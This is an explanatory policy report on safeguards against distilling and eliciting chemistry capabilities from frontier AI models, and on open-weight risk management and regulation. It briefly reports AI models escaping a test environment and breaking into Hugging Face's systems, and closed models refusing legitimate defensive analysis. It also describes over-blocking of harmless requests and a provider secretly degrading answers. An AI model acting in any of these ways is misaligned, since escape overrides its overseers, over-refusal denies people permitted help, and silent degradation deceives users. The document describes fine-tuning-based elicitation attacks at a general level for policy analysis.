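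Distillation also appears in Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report's only case involving Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, was one of illicit distillation. The cases in all other areas of misuse involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The distillation case shows that restrictions on the strongest models had not ended attempts to copy them, but a single case doesn't show that the safeguards against distillation are weaker than the others.

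### Who the customer is

Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that frontier providers could reserve some scientific capabilities for vetted users, or adopt "Know Your Customer" policies to detect elicitation attacks. The term comes from finance, where banks must establish who their customers are and what business they do, so that they can recognise transactions that don't fit. An AI provider with similar information could treat thousands of questions about solvents from a paint manufacturer as unremarkable, but might look more closely at the same questions from someone with no stated reason to ask them.

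Identity checks discourage people who do not want their name on record, and they give investigators somewhere to start if something goes wrong. But they can't show what someone intends. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists had real qualifications and might well have passed a check on their education. Identity checks therefore work best when combined with pattern detection.

Anthropic has introduced selective identity checks. According to AI Productivity's *Claude May Ask Users to Verify Their Identity in Certain Situations*, which describes an Anthropic support article, certain features or contexts can trigger a check, but most people doing everyday tasks will probably never see one.

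Trusted access gives vetted users capabilities that the provider withholds from the public. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced a plan to let a small number of researchers from life science organisations use the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards. The safeguards against cyberattacks would stay on.

In August, Anthropic wrote that researchers in biology and chemistry would remain limited to its Opus models while it set up access with the US government. By September, it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, participants get Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards designed for professional research and development. At that point, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. In November, Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2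 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the programme had recently expanded, and invited organisations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply.

Applying is a small burden for a researcher at a large American institute, but a student, a school teacher or a scientist at a small company abroad is less likely to get in. Chemists may also fit the programme badly, because its name and purpose concern the life sciences. Someone who develops dyes or battery materials has no obvious place in it, even though the June restrictions also covered chemistry.

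Vetting also concentrates the risk in fewer people. Vetted users can get better scientific answers than the public can, and the study suggests that answers from stronger models make better training material. Checking an organisation's credentials once is therefore not enough. The provider also needs to know how the organisation uses the answers, particularly if it trains its own models on them.

### Weaker answers for everyone

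Anthropic limited what most customers could get from Fable 5. If a classifier detected a request related to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or distillation, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. It applied to most requests about biology and chemistry, including many that were obviously harmless, because Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly and had not yet developed narrower safeguards.

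Anthropic's main example of its models' growing scientific ability came from gene therapy. Without specific training for the task, its strongest models were better than specialised software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a harmless virus. Anthropic restricted distillation because a copy of Fable 5's abilities could reach the public without adequate safeguards. The January study raised a similar concern, but Anthropic was writing about competitors making large-scale copies.

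A provider can weaken an elicitation attack without identifying the attacker by sending all chemistry questions to a weaker fallback model, which limits how good the teacher is. An open model that scores 60 points and closes 40 percent of the gap to a frontier model at 90 reaches 72, by the formula F = W + r(S − W). With a fallback model at 80, the open model reaches only 68, so the fallback removes four of the twelve points that the attack would have added.

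These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a fallback slows the attack without stopping it. Opus 4.8 was also newer than Claude Opus 4, and harmless answers from Claude Opus 4 had already improved Llama much more than those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A much weaker fallback model would give more protection but would also be less useful to honest users.

How much users lose from the fallback depends on how far apart the two models are. According to the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, Fable 5 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 wherever the classifiers intervened. A user whose chemistry question triggered the classifiers therefore got second-best answers while paying for the best model, which is still much better than a refusal. At launch, fewer than 5 percent of all sessions involved any fallback.

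In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Constantin reports that the over-blocking became a running joke among users, and that harmless requests sometimes stopped a session in the middle of a task. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, says in Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. If such customers move to a provider with fewer restrictions, Anthropic loses revenue and the public gains little safety.

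### Storing conversations

Anthropic also began requiring 30-day storage of all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, including traffic from business customers. It said it would use the data only for safety purposes, would not train new models on it, and would log every time staff looked at it. One purpose was to detect attacks that span many requests. An elicitation attack is of this kind, and a provider that deletes each exchange immediately has little chance of noticing the pattern.

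Banks, hospitals and law firms often have strong reasons not to leave their data with a supplier, and by September Anthropic had partly relaxed its retention requirement. It let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without any data retention until a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, was ready. Anthropic developed that system with more than 100 customers. The data stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and by default the customer also carries out any human review.

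Anthropic says the new system does not weaken protection against misuse. This is plausible when the threat is a rogue employee, because a hospital or a bank has good reason to investigate its own staff. It is less clear when the customer itself is the threat, because protection then relies on Anthropic having chosen its eligible customers well, which again depends on identity checks.

### What later versions changed

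By the time Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August, fallbacks went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. The company described the narrower classifier in terms of biology and medicine, so it is unclear how much easier asking Fable ordinary questions about industrial chemistry became.

The switch to Opus 5 may have mattered as much as the narrower classifier. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. Users whose questions went to the fallback model therefore lost less than before, as did anyone collecting answers for training. On one test of scientific research by AI agents, Anthropic measured 29.0 percent for Opus 5 and 24.7 percent for Fable 5, a difference that could be due to chance. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 percent on the same test in September. By that measure, the restriction withheld little over the summer and much more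 once Fable 5.1 was out, although Anthropic had hardly changed the rule.

Fable 5.1 also came with stronger measures against distillation, including one that blocks a publicly documented way of extracting Claude's reasoning. This should make it harder to copy how Claude works through a problem, but it does less to stop a method that relies on the answers Claude gives to everyone. Fable 5.2, released in November, kept strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

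### The dispute over hidden limits

The most heated argument about Fable 5 was over a restriction that users could not see. The system card, which Interconnects quotes at length, said that Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models by altering the prompt or adjusting the model itself. Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, and users would not be notified or switched to another model.

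Some later accounts confuse the hidden limits on frontier model development with the distillation safeguard. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), for example, describes those limits as a response to distillation. According to the system card, only those limits were hidden, and users could see distillation fallbacks from the start. The two overlap in purpose, however, since both make it harder for other developers to catch up with Anthropic.

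Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Critics cared less about the number than about the principle that a tool should either do what the user asks or admit that it won't. Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the model for his own work on building models, and that the policy looked more like a way to protect Anthropic's lead than a safety measure. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow down AI that improves itself, it should stop using its own top model for frontier development and let everyone else use it (Fortune, 2026).

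Anthropic defended the safeguard by saying that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and that the safeguard avoided helping the developers most willing to break those terms. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports both the company's stated concern about accelerating AI development and critics' suspicion that it did not want to help its competitors. Anthropic could have had both motives. The safeguard could still be useful in that case, but a mixed motive is a good reason to let outsiders examine it.

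Within days, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, with flagged requests going to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026) reproduces its explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms, which had let the company release the model sooner. Anthropic now called this "the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop the restriction altogether. Lambert thought the damage to trust remained.

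In chemistry, there is a strong argument for telling users when they are getting less than the model's best answer. Secretly weakening answers could help against elicitation attacks, since an attacker who did not know the answers were poor would train a model on them. But every detector also flags honest people. Weakened answers can do more harm to them in chemistry than in programming, where they waste time, because a student who follows poor advice about handling a chemical could be hurt.

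The Stimson Center objects more broadly to restricting access at all. It argues that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies while causing only a short delay, because open models soon catch up. It would rather focus on making society more resilient. Its argument is mainly about cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. Chemistry offers defenders no equally direct benefit, so a delay of a few months may be more valuable there. But the concern about power applies whenever one company decides which scientists may ask which questions.

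### Other frontier providers

Kaunismaa and colleagues found that answers from successive OpenAI models also made Llama better at the weapons tasks, so the problem is not specific to Claude. One provider's restrictions achieve little if a comparable model elsewhere answers the same questions without checks.

OpenAI has taken some similar steps. In April 2025 it began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some of its advanced models through its programming interface. That August, with the release of GPT-5, it announced a special access programme for vetted life science researchers.

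Like Anthropic's safeguards, these measures and the biological weapons classifiers that some other companies use address threats other than elicitation attacks. Companies also have an incentive to keep them light, because customers can leave. Sharing information about suspicious accounts is less of a burden than restricting everyone's answers, and Anthropic says that reports from other companies helped it identify some of the distillation campaigns. But a company can warn others about an elicitation attack only if it first recognises that a customer asking about harmless chemistry is suspicious.

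## What open-model developers and governments can do

A frontier provider that suspects an elicitation attack can close the account or restrict the model. The company that made the open-weight model can do neither, because the attacker has a copy. It has to take any steps to reduce the danger before it publishes the weights.

### Why release is the last point of control

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which it could do because it runs GPT-4o on its own servers. That August it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people came to download more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If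 that model had a similar problem, OpenAI could stop offering the file but could not delete the copies people already had.

A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights. This helps companies that build legitimate products on the model, but anyone else can switch it off. Licence terms offer little more protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes that the licence explicitly prohibited.

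A developer also can't assume that only experts will have an altered model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one capable team can remove a model's protections and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. Sites such as Hugging Face therefore keep some control that the developer has lost, since they can check who downloads a model or take down a dangerous version. But an attacker who alters a model privately has no reason to upload it, so there may be no version for a site to take down.

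### Testing what a model could become

Kaunismaa and colleagues propose that open-weight developers test how dangerous a model could become after fine-tuning, taking future frontier models into account. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* reports that the attack works better when the frontier model is more capable. An open model could therefore pass every test at release and become more dangerous a year later, when attackers can fine-tune it on the outputs of a better frontier model.

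In the earlier invented example, fine-tuning closed 40 percent of the gap between an open model at 20 and a frontier model at 100, raising the open model to 52, just past the danger line of 50. If it closed only 35 percent, the open model would reach 48. The developer has to predict both how good frontier models will become and how much of their ability will carry over, and a modest error in either prediction can change whether the open model is expected to cross the line.

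A worst-case test that trains the model on today's openly dangerous material could still underestimate what harmless answers will do later. Dangerous material should help a model at least as much as harmless material only when the same teacher writes both. In the January study, harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus helped Llama more than harmful answers from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The forecast only needs to hold until a better open model is freely available, because attackers then have little reason to improve the old one. If open models keep advancing at their current pace, a developer mainly needs to consider the next few generations of frontier models. It could estimate the trend by testing its model with teacher models released at different times, and leave a margin for error. The forecast would be rough, but more useful than a test that ignores future teachers.

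### The gpt-oss precedent

OpenAI ran a test of this general kind before it released gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company fine-tuned the larger model as a malicious user might, then measured whether it reached "High" capability, a level in OpenAI's safety framework, in biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it did not, even when fine-tuned with OpenAI's own advanced training tools.

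OpenAI also ran its biology tests on other companies' open models. It judged that the release was unlikely to significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives a less reassuring summary. Zhang writes that OpenAI's separate research paper on the tests found that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities, and that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below a frontier closed model on one test of practical laboratory knowledge. Both accounts can be true, because a release can add some capability without adding much, and OpenAI's model card does not claim that gpt-oss added none.

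The precedent shows that a developer can test an altered version of its model before release. It is weaker evidence about elicitation attacks, because its conclusion applied to the training methods and models of August 2025. The comparison with other open models also covered only biology, so it provides little evidence about chemistry.

Comparing each release with the open models already available can also miss a gradual increase in danger. If ten successive releases each add 5 percent to some measure of danger, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the total increase is about 63 percent. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

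Few open-weight developers could match the resources OpenAI put into its tests, and a weak attempt at fine-tuning would make a model look safer than it is. Government institutes could run the tests for smaller developers, which would also keep companies from judging their own products. However, Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

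### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) did this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They drew up a list of specialised terms and searched the training data for documents containing at least two of them. The stricter version of their filter removed all of those documents, about 8 percent of the pre-training collection. In the other version, a classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as acceptable. The filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model.

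O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on text related to biological threats, to see how quickly the missing knowledge would return. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustment to the weights) and 300 million tokens (words and word fragments). Protections that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtering also did not visibly reduce unrelated abilities.

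This is an impressive result for an open-weight safeguard, but filtering does not protect against someone who supplies the dangerous knowledge in the prompt. A filtered model can still reason about a document it is given or finds with a search tool, so filtering helps most when the information is hard to find elsewhere.

The models were also small, at 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training the unfiltered one when it could answer half the questions on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would get a quarter right. A much larger model might infer more from the data left after filtering, so it is hard to know whether filtering would work as well at that size.

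### Why filtering may not stop harmless chemistry data

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on harmless general encyclopaedia text, and the models' knowledge of biological threats did not improve. However, they did not test fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers in a neighbouring science. In the chemistry study, training on distant subjects helped Llama much less than training on harmless chemistry, so a filter that withstands fine-tuning on general text might do much worse against material from a related field.

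The two studies also differ in that O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer short questions about biology, while Kaunismaa and colleagues scored long procedures. A model could lack specific facts about a weapon and still become better at planning a synthesis, because that is an ordinary chemistry skill that no filter for weapons content would remove.

Filtering out all of chemistry might work better. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing research that filtering out an entire scientific field gives more durable protection than filtering out a niche topic. But a model that knew no chemistry would be useless to pharmacists, chemistry students and paint manufacturers, and few developers would want to release one. Casper and colleagues also report that one attempt at filtering, on gpt-oss, was ineffective, and say it remains an open question whether dangerous abilities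 can emerge from harmless data that passes a filter. Much the same question arises at the fine-tuning stage with elicitation attacks.

Filtering may still help, because most of the weapons-specific detail in Llama's answers probably came from its original training. If so, a filter could remove much of what the attack draws out. So far the biology result is only a promising lead, but researchers could test whether filtering works for chemistry by building chemistry versions of the filtered models and repeating the January study on them under controlled conditions.

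### Unlearning and modular training

Filtering has to happen before a model's main training, so a developer that finds a gap in its filter may have to train the model again from scratch. Unlearning is meant to avoid this by training a finished model to lose selected knowledge. Tse and colleagues say that so far such methods tend to obscure hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and warn that the usual evaluations can make these protections look more durable than they are.

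Modular training is a newer approach in which the developer separates selected capabilities into different parts of the model during pre-training and leaves the dangerous parts out of the published version. In principle, the developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted scientists. Researchers have shown that modular training works only on a small scale so far.

Both methods require someone to draw a line between dangerous chemistry and the rest. Frontier providers have the same difficulty with classifiers, and an elicitation attack uses material from the permitted side of the line. A withheld module would stop the attack only if it contained something the attacker could not replace with general chemical skill.

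### What the proposed frameworks would require

Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. Their framework is the most detailed of the recent proposals. Before release, a developer would fine-tune its model for the worst case, give auditors full access to the weights, and compare the model with tools that people can already get. It would then place the model in one of three zones:

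- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone alters the model, so the developer can release the weights.
- **Yellow:** the developer releases the model in stages, or only to approved users.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

They would also set the danger threshold lower for an open model than for a closed one of equal ability, because no provider will monitor its use. Their example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested it first, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights last. Z.AI is not a neutral judge of its own conduct, but the case shows that a commercial open-weight developer can delay publication for testing.

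Before any of this, Zhang would have developers describe the attackers they have in mind by their technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. He compares this to medical researchers fixing their analysis before a trial so that they can't choose a convenient one afterwards. This step would be useful here because a developer that considered only trained chemists who can't fine-tune models would miss the elicitation attack.

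Özcan and colleagues had proposed a stricter principle the year before, that developers should release advanced weights only if they have credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which seems right because nobody can reverse a release. But if Krueger is correct that tests cannot show safety, a strict reading of the principle would rule out nearly every advanced open model, so a regulator would have to decide how much evidence is enough.

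None of these proposals fully addresses future teacher models. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat their tests after a material change to their own model, such as new training data or new tools. They do not list another company's release of a stronger frontier model as a reason to retest, although such a release makes an elicitation attack more effective. Retesting a model whose weights are already public could not undo its release, but it could give warning and change a decision about the next release.

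They also recommend lighter measures for models well below the frontier. This makes sense for most risks and keeps costs down for universities and small companies. But the student models in the January study were weaker than their teacher models, and a wider gap leaves more room for improvement. An exemption should therefore depend on how dangerous a model could become as well as how far behind it is today.

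### The dispute over open weights

The question became a public dispute in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August. The signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

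The signatories argue that open weights let universities, hospitals and small firms use advanced AI without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier. They also say more competition lowers costs and spreads the benefits. They acknowledge that developers lose control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they say defenders need models comparable to attackers', and that outside researchers find flaws a single company would miss. EleutherAI, a research group whose staff helped write *Deep Ignorance*, also signed, which shows that a group can support open weights and still work on their risks.

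An incident that month gave the defensive argument some support. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Commercial closed models refused on security grounds to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so it used open models that it could run itself, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The example is strong for cybersecurity but weaker for chemical weapons, where defenders gain less from open models.

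Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with action against industrial-scale distillation and tighter controls on chip sales to China.

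Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worries that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing a defence would take years. He wants tests to settle such questions case by case. The tests would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

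David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, attributed Anthropic's position to a desire to avoid competition. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) also reports his view that treating Chinese models as tainted by intellectual property theft would badly damage American open-source development, because American companies build on those models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that the company nominally opposes banning open-weight models but wants to ban "everything that makes them good".

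The critics have a point about the effects. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and restrictions on chips and distillation would weaken some of its cheapest competitors. Even if open and closed models faced identical tests, a developer could still sell a closed model found to be dangerous by adding classifiers and identity checks, but might have to leave a dangerous open model unpublished. Amodei replies that protecting American AI companies from competition "has never been my goal". He says the tests would apply to closed models, including Anthropic's own, and would spare less capable models from startups and universities.

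Supporters of open models have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, and Axios observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, accuses the signatories of wanting other companies' products to become cheap while keeping their own closed. He considers sufficiently advanced open-weight models unsafe whatever their developers do. As a compromise, he mentions letting researchers study a model's internal workings without publishing its weights, which would preserve some of the scientific benefit.

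These motives are a reason to have independent parties do the testing, but not a reason to reject testing. For chemical weapons, the case for testing models is stronger than the case for banning Chinese ones. All but one of the open-weight models in the January study's main experiment came from American companies, and an attacker would not care where a model was made.

Both sides say they favour targeted action against unlawful distillation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* sets out how the US government could respond to the campaigns that Anthropic described. The government would first impose export restrictions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, then limit their access to American cloud computing, and finally bar them from dealing with US businesses if they did not stop. The article acknowledges that China might retaliate by restricting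 exports of critical minerals. Sanctions might deter large companies with something to lose, but they would do little to stop a small group that collects chemistry answers in secret.

### Rules in force and rules proposed

California's SB 53 already requires frontier developers to disclose how they govern and reduce risks. By the time of the July dispute, the White House had also sent frontier companies a draft framework for testing their models. The framework was officially voluntary, though Mowshowitz considers it mandatory in practice. He notes that the government had already used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 temporarily.

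Members of Congress proposed two bills that summer. The FRONTIER Act would create national requirements for safety plans, model reports and incident reports, and would permanently override state rules. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large providers to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers. It would not cover open-weight models that people run themselves, because nobody can switch those off. Mowshowitz supports the bill but points out that it effectively exempts open models because they lack a basic safety feature.

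The European Union's AI Act is binding and covers open models as well as closed ones. It requires providers of the most capable models, which it classes as posing systemic risk, to evaluate and adversarially test them, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The accompanying Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. A company that substantially changes an open model can also become a provider with legal obligations, though someone secretly building a weapon would presumably ignore them.

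China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services are also binding and apply to both kinds of model. According to Özcan and colleagues, they focus mainly on content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less on testing for dangerous capabilities. A national standards committee, TC260, has since recommended that model providers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. Tse and colleagues say their own framework is consistent with this advice, but both are voluntary.

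Zhang finds that governments have mostly enforced transparency on weapons and cyberattacks and left the technical measures to companies. Europe's testing requirement comes closest to what Kaunismaa and colleagues propose, and regulators could interpret it to include testing a model after fine-tuning it on a frontier model's harmless answers. Elsewhere, an open-weight developer could probably comply with every rule in force without running such a test.
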